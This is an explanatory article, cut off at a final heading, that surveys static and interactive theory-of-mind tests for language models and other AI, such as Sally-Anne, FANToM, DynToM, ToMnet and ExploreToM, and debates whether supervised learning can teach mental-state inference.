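# Static and interactive tests of theory of mind in AI, and the limits of supervised learning for inferring mental states

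## Theory of mind and how machines are tested for it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others, and to use these attributions to predict their behavior or respond to them. For example, someone who sees a colleague at a locked door patting every pocket infers that she wants to get in and believes she has her keys with her. Psychologists have studied this ability in apes and children since the 1970s. Since the late 2010s, computer scientists have used their tests on artificial intelligence, especially large language models (LLMs). These are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Researchers disagree about whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine as in a child.

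### From chimpanzees to children

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They defined having a theory of mind as imputing mental states to oneself and others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. They deferred the question of whether the theory is accurate or complete.

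The subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage struggling to reach bananas. In one tape the bananas hung too high, and in another they lay outside the bars. In the other two a box stood in his way, and in one of these it held heavy cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds of each tape, offered Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks.

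Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah understood what the man wanted and chose accordingly, but there were simpler explanations. She might have matched the objects in the photograph to the objects on the screen, which they ruled out by putting every object into every tape. She might also have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, and they conceded that this experiment could not exclude that possibility. Researchers now use the term "shortcut" for a simple rule of this kind that gives the right answers on a test without the reasoning its designers had in mind. The worry about shortcuts is therefore as old as the term "theory of mind" itself. The form of the test is equally old, since Sarah watched a recording and picked from a set of options, and her choices had no effect on the man in the cage.

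According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS), primatologists answered the 1978 question with "no" and set it aside, while researchers who worked with children took it up. When a person's belief is true, a child can predict what that person will do from the facts alone, without considering their mind. The researchers therefore needed false-belief tasks, in which the experimenter asks what someone will think or do when their belief no longer matches the facts.

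Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the first well-known task of this kind in 1983. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) retell it in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, a boy called Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is out at the playground, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children must say where Maxi will look when he comes home. Wimmer and Perner's abstract, on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, reports that none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of two such stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Forgetting explains little of this, since the middle group had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

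### The Sally-Anne task, step by step

The version that became standard is simpler. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, compared autistic children with typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome, and for this purpose they cut the story down to a short puppet play:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket.
2. Sally leaves the room and can no longer see what happens there.
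3. Anne moves the marble from the basket to her own box.
4. Sally comes back.

The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble (the belief question), where the marble really is (the reality question) and where it was at the start (the memory question). The correct answers are the basket, the box and the basket. A child who says that Sally will look in the box has missed that Sally does not know what the child knows. The reality and memory questions are controls that guard against a child getting the belief question right by luck.

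The controls do not rule out other explanations for a correct answer. The belief question and the memory question have the same answer, so a child who habitually names the first hiding place could get both right without thinking about Sally. Failure is ambiguous too. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child has to follow two characters through a narrative, appreciate that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the object was and where it is now. A child who understands belief may still fail at any of these.

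Sally's belief about the marble is a first-order belief. A belief about someone else's belief, such as "Ben thinks that Ann thinks X", is second-order, and each further level of nesting raises the order by one. Perner and Wimmer tested second-order belief in 1985 with a story about an ice-cream van. The ice-cream man tells Mary and John that he will stay in the park, and Mary goes home. He then tells John that he is moving to the church. On the way there he meets Mary and tells her as well, but John does not know this. The children were asked where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream. The correct answer is the park, and children of six and seven could give it. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four levels of nesting, beyond which people become uncomfortable.

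### From puppets to text

To turn this into a test for machines, researchers need to do little more than write the play down. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*, Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) generated many very short stories from a fixed grammar. In a typical story, Anne and Sally enter the kitchen, where the milk is in the fridge. Sally leaves, and Anne moves the milk to the pantry. The story is followed by a question about memory, reality, Sally's belief, or Anne's belief about Sally's belief.

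They also varied the story. If Sally never leaves the kitchen, she will look in the pantry, so a program that always names the first location fails. In a third variant, Anne leaves after moving the milk, and Sally returns and sees it in the pantry. Sally will then look in the pantry, but Anne thinks she will look in the fridge. The researchers counted a neural network as successful only if it got more than 95% right across the whole set, and none of the four kinds they tried succeeded.

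Tests for LLMs usually add a list of possible answers. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this the story-question-option format and trace it back to the Sally-Anne task. The model receives a story, a question and a few options, exactly one of which is correct, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. In the best-known early study of LLMs, Michal Kosinski used false-belief tasks with and without a change of location. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as a six-year-old.

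How to interpret such a score depends on what it means to "have" a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, distinguish two definitions. Under the first, a model has theory of mind if its answers match those that people give. Under the second, it must also reach those answers by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication, where a table of stored products gives the right answers, but nobody would call looking them up multiplying. They also discuss the mirror test, which an animal passes by touching a dot on its own forehead after seeing its reflection. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever a red dot comes into view, and the robot would pass without recognising anything. That would not make the mirror test worthless for animals. Similarly, the Sally-Anne task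 can still be a reasonable test for children even if a machine can pass it in an uninteresting way.

### DynToM, a test in which minds change

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind*, objected instead that existing benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) capture a mind at a single moment. Their benchmark, DynToM, follows characters over time. For each of 1,100 pairs of invented characters, the OpenAI model GPT-4-Turbo wrote a script of what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in five successive scenes, along with the events that cause each change. It then turned the script into dialogue. Human annotators removed material they found incoherent or implausible, between 8% and 15% at each stage. The researchers created 78,100 multiple-choice questions from the remaining 5,500 scenes.

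In one example, Angela tells Kevin, a construction worker, that he seems unhappy in his job. When they meet again a month later, the job has got worse, and Angela has looked up training programmes for him. The question is how her emotion changed between the two scenes. The options are that it did not change, that it went from concern to sadness, or that it went from concern to growing concern and worry. The last is correct because that is the change written in the script. Just over a quarter of the questions concern a single scene. The rest are about whether a state changed from one scene to the next, how one state caused another, or how a state developed across all five scenes.

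Ten graduate students averaged 77.7% on a 30% sample of DynToM. The best of ten models, GPT-4o, reached 64.0%, and the models on average trailed the students by 44.7 percentage points. GPT-4o beat the students at identifying what a character does in a given scene (95.1% against 76.7%) but fell far behind on questions about changing beliefs (44.5% against 77.6%). All ten models are now out of date, so the gap reflects the models of 2024 and 2025 more than a limit on LLMs in general. Accuracy on DynToM also partly measures agreement with GPT-4-Turbo, because the correct option is whatever GPT-4-Turbo wrote in the script, and careful human readers disagreed with it on more than a fifth of the questions.

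### Three distinctions

In a static test, the material is fixed in advance, and nothing the model says or does changes it. In an interactive test, the model's words or actions change what happens next. DynToM has "dynamic" in its title because the characters' mental states change between scenes, but it is static by this standard, since the scenes stay the same whatever the model answers. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) is also static, despite the word "Interactions" in its subtitle, because its questions are about finished conversations that characters leave and rejoin.

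Tests also differ in whether the model is an observer or a participant. An observer answers questions about others from outside the scene, whereas a participant acts inside it and is affected by the result. Kim and colleagues describe the model in their test as an "omniscient observer", since it reads the whole conversation, including the parts that some characters missed. The model can be an observer even when the test uses a game. In *Observer, Not Player* (2025), the model watches others play a game, and its score depends on how closely its forecasts match the distribution of outcomes.

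In *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, the model itself plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time, for instance Rock. The opponent hardly reacts to the model, but the test is still barely interactive, because each move the model makes decides who wins the round and enters the record on which the model bases its next move.

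Riemer and colleagues use this game to separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind is predicting or reporting what another agent thinks or will do. Functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions well for the particular partner one faces. Several of the models they tested soon predicted the opponent's next move correctly but kept playing all three moves about equally often. They measure this failure as regret, the reward the best possible response would have earned minus the reward actually earned. If a win counts as one point and a loss as minus one, always playing Paper against Rock earns one point per round. An even mixture of moves earns zero on average, so its regret is one point per round. An experimenter can investigate the source of such a failure by adding an oracle condition, a control run in which the model is told what it would otherwise have to infer, here that the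 opponent will always play Rock. If the model still plays badly, poor inference cannot be the whole explanation.

The remaining distinction concerns how the model is trained rather than how it is tested. Supervised learning means training a model on examples paired with correct answers, or labels. As van Duijn and colleagues explain, the program makes a guess, a formula measures how far the guess is from the label, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the researchers test the program on examples it has not seen. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained their networks this way on 10,000 examples, with the right container as the label. Training measures error against the labels even when the labels are wrong. When the researchers deliberately gave some belief questions false answers, so that two kinds of story no longer differed,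 one type of network learned the false answers more easily than it had learned the true ones.

Labels can take forms other than words. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced ToMnet, a network that takes recordings of simple artificial agents moving about a grid as input and predicts what the agents will do. The labels were the agents' next steps and, in one experiment, their beliefs about where objects were. Some of the agents worked under partial observability, meaning that each saw or heard only part of what happened, so they could be wrong about the grid just as Sally is wrong about the marble. The researchers had labels for belief because they had trained the agents to estimate where objects were, but nobody has such direct access to a person's beliefs.

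There are two main alternatives to training on labelled answers. In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the outcome was but doesn't specify what the model should have done. In learning from general text, the model predicts the next fragment of ordinary writing, and the text itself supplies the answer. Most chatbots are trained first on general text, and also with labelled answers and reinforcement learning. For them, the useful question is whether the training included answers to questions about mental states. This can be hard to determine because the Maxi story and its solution are widely available online.

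Researchers can choose how to test a model independently of how it was trained. For example, Gong and colleagues took models trained on general text and trained some versions further on theory-of-mind questions, using labels or rewards. They then tested all the versions in conversation with simulated or real users.

| Example | Does the material react to the model? | Role of the model | Main source of its training |
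|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen stories, Nematzadeh and colleagues | No | Observer | Labelled answers |
| ToMnet, Rabinowitz and colleagues | No | Observer | Labelled actions and beliefs |
| FANToM, Kim and colleagues | No | Observer | General text, then training to follow instructions |
| DynToM, Xiao and colleagues | No | Observer | General text, then training to follow instructions |
| Rock, paper, scissors, Riemer and colleagues | Barely: the result changes, the opponent does not | Participant | General text, in some models also training to follow instructions |
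| Conversation with a user, Gong and colleagues | Yes | Participant | General text, in some versions also labels or rewards for theory of mind |

Researchers disagree about which of these features matters most. Some think static observer tests are sound in principle and that better questions can fix their faults. Others think it is a mistake to treat inferring mental states as learning from labelled answers. A third group, including Riemer and colleagues, argues that a model's theory of mind shows only in how well it adapts to a partner, so researchers must test it as a participant.

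## The case for static observer tests

Most researchers who test theory of mind in language models make the model an observer. This is partly because the tests descend from the Sally-Anne task, in which the child watches the scene from outside. The other reason is that language researchers usually measure comprehension by asking a question about a passage. Nematzadeh and colleagues, for example, generated their kitchen stories with a procedure borrowed from bAbI, an existing set of reading exercises for machines.

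The writer of a static test decides who saw what in the story, so the right answer is known in advance and nobody has to judge whether a reply was good enough. This makes marking easy, so researchers can ask thousands of questions. People and models can also answer exactly the same items, which is hard to arrange in a game or conversation that takes a different course each time. A question about belief tests inference separately from planning, whereas someone who loses at cards may have misread her opponent or simply played badly.

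Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen benchmarks in their survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, and the model is a passive observer in all of them. Nine use narratives, three use conversations and one uses both. All thirteen cover beliefs, five cover nothing else, and only two cover emotions. Even NegotiationToM consists of questions about negotiations that other people have already finished. In an appendix, Chen, Jiang and colleagues list four interactive candidates, which they describe as not yet widely used for LLMs. One of the four is itself a set of multiple-choice questions about a grid world.

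The count somewhat overstates how dominant the format is, since the survey was designed to cover story-based tests. But *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that most work relied on false-belief tests, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) lists newer benchmarks built on recommendation and persuasion dialogues. Chen, Jiang and colleagues consider passive benchmarks insufficient.

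### What the format showed in 2023

Two studies published in 2024 make the best case for static observer tests. They tested models from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the designs are still relevant.

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested eleven models on forty false-belief tasks. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reused the items, half involved an object that someone moves while the main character is away, and half involved a container with a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote all the tasks by hand, so that no model could have memorised them.

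Each task consisted of eight scenarios: one with a false belief, three close copies in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each of these four. A model had to get all eight right to pass. With these controls, a program that always repeats the label would fail, as would one that assumes characters are always mistaken. A model guessing between two answers would pass about once in 256 attempts. The older models solved no tasks, two models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20%, and GPT-4 solved 75%.

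In their letter to the journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) credited Kosinski for these controls but asked for more. They recommended studying LLMs the way researchers study animal minds, by ruling out simple explanations one by one and building a case from many converging experiments. They said associative learning was among the explanations still to be ruled out.

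*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) used five kinds of test: false beliefs, irony, hints, faux pas, and "strange stories" about things like lies and misunderstandings. Each model took each test in fifteen separate chats. A group of 250 people took the same tests, and follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907. For every test that was already published, the researchers also wrote new items with the same logic but different content.

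People and models were both nearly perfect on false-belief tests. GPT-4 did better than people on irony, hints and strange stories, but worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes she will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 usually answered that this was unclear from the story. Only two of 349 responses were that the character knew.

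The researchers then asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, and GPT-4 got every item right. They concluded that the model could make the inference but was too cautious to commit to it. LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, had beaten people on the original faux pas test, where the right answer to the key question is always "no". The researchers wrote new stories in three versions, implying that the speaker did not know, implying that the speaker did know, or leaving the matter open. People and GPT-4 shifted their answers accordingly. LLaMA2-70B answered in much the same way whether the story implied that the speaker knew or left the matter open, so its earlier success probably came from a tendency to answer that the speaker did not know. A comparison like this would be difficult to run in a live conversation, which may take a different course after the first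 reply.

The same study also raises doubts about whether giving people and models identical items makes for a fair comparison. To pass a false-belief task, people have to set aside what they know about the object. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model with no standpoint of its own may not face this difficulty. They also gave 757 people some altered false-belief items that GPT models were known to fail, and the people failed on half of the alterations too. A model's error on an item therefore means little unless people have been tested on the same item.

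de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated several classic tests on newer models that reason step by step before they answer. GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes on first- and second-order Sally-Anne stories, and GPT-5 made none on the strange stories either. The exceptions were two of seven newly written variants of simple tasks, on which every model failed most or all of the questions. In one, Lin moves a flower from a chest to a suitcase while Adu is at school. Claude identified this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers think the catch is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. Apart from such items, the classic tests hardly separate current models from one another any more.

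### When a prediction is all that is needed

Static observer tests also match some of the ways people use models. Suppose a teacher shows a chatbot a pupil's wrong answers and asks what the pupil believes about fractions. Because the teacher will choose the next exercise and deal with the consequences, the model only needs to identify the misconception, which is the ability a static observer test measures.

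Strachan and colleagues note a gap between reasoning about beliefs and using that reasoning to make decisions. The gap does little harm in this kind of use, because a person makes the decision. However, their faux pas results raise a question about scoring. If someone in Jill's position wondered whether to take offence, a good reply would be that Lisa probably didn't know, but that the story doesn't settle it. A test with a single correct answer gives no credit for that caveat and may mark the whole reply wrong.

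The argument applies only partly to advising. An adviser usually hears one side of a story and may need to ask a question before answering. The adviser also has to judge what the person asking already knows and how they will take the reply, which a test about characters in a story does not measure. The argument does not apply at all to an AI agent that itself negotiates with people or writes to them.

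### Wider coverage and harder stories

Defenders of the format accept that early benchmarks were narrow and easy, and they have tried to improve them. *ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines eight established psychological tasks with a catalogue of abilities that psychologists had compiled for studying young children. Its 2,860 questions cover 31 abilities, from recognising hidden emotions to understanding white lies. In one story, Mike wins a piano competition and his brother praises him, yet Mike feels guilty rather than proud. The best of the four possible explanations is that his brother has been working without a break to pay for the lessons.

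The team wrote every question from scratch because published psychological tests were probably already in the training data. They chose multiple choice because hiring experts to mark free answers is expensive, and the experts do not always agree. Team members answered one another's questions and discussed their disagreements until they agreed on 99.4% of the questions. Twenty graduate students averaged 85.4% across the eight tasks, and the best model, a version of GPT-4, averaged 75.3%.

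However, GPT-4 beat the students on only one task, the false-belief task. Chen, Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many formulaic false-belief stories that a model can learn from. This supports their case for a broad benchmark, since one made up only of such stories would have ranked GPT-4 above people. Chen, Jiang and colleagues point out that choosing the correct letter on a multiple-choice test does not show whether the model understood the question.

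Any fixed set of questions also ages, as models improve and items leak into training data. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, therefore built a generator, ExploreToM, that searches for stories a chosen model gets wrong. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a plausible setting, with names, rooms, objects and topics of conversation.
2. A hand-written program defines the possible actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a piece of news in private. After each action, the program updates the facts and every character's beliefs, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. A character may also watch in secret or miss something while looking at a phone.
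3. The program derives questions and answers from this record, without any help from a language model.
4. A search procedure called A* (pronounced "A star") builds the story up a few actions at a time, and keeps extending whichever unfinished story looks most promising.

A* gives each unfinished story *s* a score, f(s) = g(s) + h(s), and extends the lowest-scoring stories first. The first term, g(s), is the share of questions about the story so far that the target model answers correctly, so a low value means a hard story. The second, h(s), is lower when the story is more likely to end up meeting the researcher's requirements, for instance three characters and two rooms. To compute it, the program tries 50 random continuations and multiplies the share that don't meet the requirements by 0.1.

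Suppose the model correctly answers 40% of the questions about one unfinished story, and 30 of the 50 continuations qualify. The score is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.44. For another story, the model's accuracy is 35% and only 10 continuations qualify, so the score is 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.43. The search ranks the second story higher because its score is lower. Because the weight of 0.1 is small, the ranking usually depends on the difficulty of the story.

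In a manual check of 100 questions, the human answer matched the computed one 99 times. On the combinations of actions where each model did worst, accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama-3.1-70B. On a random sample of questions from stories built to be hard for each model, GPT-4o scored 61% and Llama 57%. Simply generating many stories and keeping the hardest produced a set only two percentage points easier than searching for hard stories did.

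A story can be hard for reasons unrelated to its characters' mental states. Sclar and colleagues call a question "interesting" if the answer depends on which character it concerns. GPT-4o averaged 58% on interesting questions and only 37% on the others, which can be answered by keeping track of people and objects, without considering who believes what. The researchers reply that tracking beliefs about the world requires tracking the world. That is reasonable, but it also means that a low score on ExploreToM may reflect poor tracking of people and objects more than poor theory of mind.

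They also used the stories for training. After a small Llama model learned from 79,700 examples, its score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a successor to the kitchen stories of Nematzadeh and colleagues, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which goes up to fourth-order beliefs. Its score on FANToM stayed near zero, at 0.3% before training and 0.2% after. Sclar and colleagues suspect that length is the reason, since FANToM's conversations can be more than three times as long as anything in the training material. Similarity to the training material may also matter, since ToMi and Hi-ToM use actions that ExploreToM can also use.

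### FANToM and the all-correct rule

Kim and colleagues changed the scoring as well as the stories. FANToM has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever. The model must then answer a set of questions about this fact. It describes in its own words what breed Kailey thinks the dog is, then picks her belief from two options. It also lists the characters who know the breed and answers yes or no to whether each character knows it. The wrong answers about Kailey's belief are designed to share more words with the conversation than the right ones do, so a model that only matches words will answer incorrectly.

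All these questions depend on who heard what. A model contradicts itself if it chooses the right belief for Kailey but then lists her among those who know the breed. Kim and colleagues call such partial success "illusory" theory of mind, so their "All" score counts a set of questions as correct only if the model gets every one right, excluding the question it answers in its own words. Under this strict rule, a model that got each of five answers right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 59% of the sets.

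| Who answered | Conditions | Sets with every answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 32 sets, 2023 | 87.5% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Direct answers | 12.3% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Prompt to think step by step | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a small Google model | After training on other FANToM conversations, 2023 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 174 sampled sets, new grader, 2026 | 67.4% |

The last row comes from a 2026 rerun that also covered Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all of which scored above 60%. The rerun used only 174 of the 870 sets to save time and money. De Haan and colleagues had also dropped a plan to run whole benchmarks on the newest models because of the cost, so static tests are only relatively cheap. The rerun also used a small language model as grader instead of the original scoring formulas. The rise from 12.3% to 67.4% is therefore not exact,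 though the change of grader is unlikely to account for most of it.

The comparison with people is less secure. The human score of 87.5% comes from eleven students who split 32 sets among them and got 28 right. With so few sets, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 95%. The students also skipped the yes-or-no questions, which Kim and colleagues considered redundant for them, so they had fewer chances to make a mistake. The models in the rerun probably did score lower than people, but the margin is uncertain, and stronger models have come out since.

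FANToM's individual questions are no longer difficult. In *Mind the Perspective* (2026), the best combination of model and reasoning method answered 97.53% of 324 belief questions correctly. The benchmark remains informative because of its all-correct rule. De Haan and colleagues suspect that this rule is why FANToM separates reasoning models from others more sharply than other benchmarks do. In November 2026, *CogRSI* still used a strict all-correct score to compare reasoning strategies.

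In the rerun, the models did better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. Some errors were failures to track who was present. Claude Opus 4.8 credited the character Nathaniel with knowing about another man's volunteering in Ecuador, although Nathaniel joined the conversation only after the story had ended. Other errors were overly cautious, much like GPT-4's answers about Lisa and the curtains. GPT-5.5 left out a character who had been present, apparently because nothing he said confirmed that he had taken in the information.

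In at least one case, the answer key was more doubtful than the model's answer. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition to Elena, who then leaves. Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The key's answer is no, because Nina was absent when he described it. The model answered yes, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena, and this is at least as good a reading of the conversation.

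How Kim and colleagues generated the conversations may explain the confusion. Their program picked characters at random to join, and its prompts to the language model described every newcomer as returning. In one printed sample, a man called Alec arrives saying "I'm back!" although he hasn't appeared earlier. Human checkers reviewed the answers to the multiple-choice belief questions, and the researchers removed the 8.6% of sets in which the checkers found errors, but some doubtful sets evidently remained. Under the all-correct rule, a single wrong answer in the key means a model that answers correctly still fails the whole set, so the highest score a careful reader could reach is somewhat below 100%.

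One remedy is to grade the reasoning along with the answer. De Haan and colleagues did this in their smaller study, giving full marks only when both were right. ExploreToM avoids the problem by computing its answers, but its bare plots are unlike anything a person would write or say. When Sclar and colleagues had a language model turn the plots into natural prose, human agreement with the computed answers fell from 99% to 89%, and they used the prose versions only for training.

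## The case against treating mental-state inference as supervised learning

Researchers who correct an answer key still assume that every question about a mind has a correct answer that someone can write down. Those who train models on such answers rely on this assumption in both training and grading. Critics object that a model can often learn to match the answers without inferring anyone's beliefs or desires, and that nobody has the answers outside stories and simulations.

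The clearest example of a supervised system is ToMnet, which learns from recordings of simple agents moving around a grid. Rabinowitz and colleagues built it to support the opposite view, that many of the first problems in theory of mind become simple learning problems once formulated well.

### How ToMnet works

The grid has 11 by 11 squares, some walls and four coloured objects. In the main experiments, an agent earns the most by first stepping on a star and then reaching the object of its favourite colour. Most agents see only a small window around themselves, typically five squares by five. ToMnet sees the whole grid and every move, but nobody tells it an agent's favourite colour or the size of its window. It consists of three neural networks:

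1. The character net reads recordings of the agent's past episodes, turns each into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The sum describes what is stable about the agent, such as its favourite colour.
2. The mental state net reads the current episode so far, together with the character summary, and produces a second summary of the agent's present state.
3. The prediction net takes both summaries and the current grid. It outputs a probability for each possible move, for each object the agent might end up reaching, and for each square the agent might visit.

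Training compares these predictions with what the agent did. For the next move, the error is −log π̂(a), where π̂(a) is the probability ToMnet assigned to the agent's actual move *a*. A probability of 0.8 gives an error of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. For agents that were not in ToMnet's training data, the average error was 1.12 without either summary, 0.86 with the character summary alone and 0.73 with both. The typical probability assigned to the true move therefore rose from about 33% with neither summary to about 48% with both.

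The false-belief test imitates the Sally-Anne task. An agent sees its favourite object, the blue one, and then walks away from it to reach the star. When it arrives, the four objects may swap places. If the agent can see the swap, it usually doesn't go back to the blue object's old spot. If the swap happens outside its field of view, it goes back there, just as Sally goes to her basket. ToMnet's input included every swap, yet it predicted that agents would change course after a visible swap and carry on after a hidden one. Unlike the agents' actual behaviour, its predictions also changed a little when the swap was distant.

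ToMnet made much the same predictions even when its training recordings contained no swaps. This surprised Rabinowitz and colleagues, who concluded that an implicit grasp of false belief can arise simply from watching competent agents. A more modest explanation is that the network learned that distant objects rarely affect the next move, which could be enough because what an agent cannot see is mostly what is far away. The researchers also mixed agents with different viewing windows, so no single distance would work for all of them, but ToMnet could have estimated a separate distance for each agent from its past episodes. Predictions alone cannot show whether estimating that distance amounts to working out what the agent sees.

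### Reading beliefs out of the agents

Up to this point, ToMnet's labels were the agents' own actions, which any observer can see. To train it to predict beliefs as well, the researchers needed examples of beliefs. They gave each agent an extra output that gave, at every step, the probability that each object was on each of the 121 squares or missing. They trained this output on the true locations, so it became the agent's best guess given what it had seen. ToMnet then learned to reproduce these guesses from the agent's movements alone, and it correctly predicted that agents with small fields of view would report more false beliefs.

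The extra output draws on the same internal memory as the part of the agent that chooses moves, but deleting it would not change how a trained agent moves. The labels are therefore closer to what Sally would answer if asked than to whatever makes her go to the basket.

Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this way of labelling would scale. It requires access to other minds that no observer has in the real world, where people learn about each other's beliefs through much sparser communication. It also requires a complete list of things to have beliefs about. Such a list is easy to make for five items on a grid, but nobody could predict another person's beliefs about everything. The researchers suggested that people's knowledge of their own minds might serve as training data instead, even if it is biased and noisy.

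ToMnet also needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) repeats the cognitive scientist Julian Jara-Ettinger's calculation that an infant who learned the same way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. The labels were the agents' next actions, which infants also see when they watch people, so this requirement is less demanding than "labelled" suggests. The calculation is a stronger objection to ToMnet as an account of how infants learn than as a way to build machines.

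### Three objections to ToMnet

Aru and Vicente (2018), in *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, objected that ToMnet saw everything, learned under supervision, and could hardly count as an agent because it never acted. They were mainly interested in brains, and they thought these features made ToMnet implausible as a model of how people learn to read minds. Infants learn without labels for other people's beliefs. From birth or soon after, their brains draw their attention to faces, eyes, hands and speech, which helps them learn about the people around them. Aru and Vicente expected machines to need similar biases.

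Only one of these objections is about supervision. An engineer could train ToMnet on the same labels with half the grid hidden, and a program that acts can still learn from labelled examples, for instance by copying an expert's moves in a game. The objection that ToMnet sees the whole grid is still serious, because an observer that sees everything never has to work out what others know that it does not. Rabinowitz and colleagues' list of future work had included limiting what ToMnet sees and putting it inside an agent that acts.

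Aru and Vicente did not reject supervision completely, since lion cubs learn to hunt by watching their mothers and children learn by imitation. They left the question of how much mindreading a system could learn from supervision alone to future research.

### The general argument, premise by premise

Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, extended the criticism to any system that learns theory of mind from a task. They wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, but the argument also fits supervised learning, with error in place of reward:

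1. No task unequivocally requires theory of mind.
2. Training rewards the score on the task and nothing else.
3. If a cheaper rule earns the same score, the system can learn that rule instead.
4. A high score after training on the task therefore does not show that the system has theory of mind.

The first premise rests on a comparison with games. Researchers can train a program to play Go on Go itself, but theory of mind has no equivalent activity, so they choose tasks that people seem to solve by thinking about minds. It is hard to tell whether even people and animals solve such tasks that way. A low-ranking chimpanzee will take food that a dominant rival cannot see, and primatologists still argue about whether it understands what the rival sees or reacts to simpler cues. Psychologists have a similar argument about what infants' gaze shows during false-belief scenes. Adults also fall back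 on rules of thumb when they are busy with another task.

One reply is that no single task has to be decisive. Kosinski's matched and reversed stories each exclude some simple rule, so fewer explanations remain for the success of a model that passes all of them. This works well for testing, but it fails once the variants are used for training, because a model can then learn a rule for each one.

Vision research supports the second and third premises, since networks have learned to identify an object by its background. Aru and colleagues list possible shortcuts for several published systems. For ToMnet, the shortcut would be some combination of positions and distances. However, they say they are not claiming that any of these systems used one. The argument therefore justifies doubt about a high score, but it cannot show that a particular system lacks theory of mind. It also applies to learning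 without labels, since a system that learns by playing games receives only a score too. Aru and colleagues also regard shortcuts as one valid way in which people and animals handle such situations.

They contrast theory of mind with vision, where deep learning had four advantages. Researchers had large collections of relevant images. They knew which changes a network should ignore, such as a shift in an object's position, and could build some of this in. They trained networks to recognise objects, which resembles at least one goal of biological vision. They also had good recordings of the visual brain for comparison. Theory of mind had none of these advantages in 2022. The lack of brain data matters mostly to people who want to explain the brain, but the lack of a suitable training goal also matters to engineers. Recognising objects is the ability they want the network to have, while saying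 where Sally will look is only one sign of theory of mind.

Aru and colleagues also point out that nobody thinks children acquire theory of mind by repeating the Sally-Anne task. Children learn about minds by living among people, and the task measures what they have learned. It can therefore be a reasonable test of theory of mind and still be a poor way to teach it. The small Llama model trained on ExploreToM stories may be an example, since what it learned did not carry over to FANToM's conversations.

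Aru and colleagues' remedies include built-in biases, human feedback, and rich simulated worlds without a fixed task. In one form of human feedback, people rate an agent's behaviour, and a second program uses supervised learning on those ratings to predict how good a behaviour is. Aru and colleagues therefore oppose training on a theory-of-mind task, not all use of labels.

### Learning from general text

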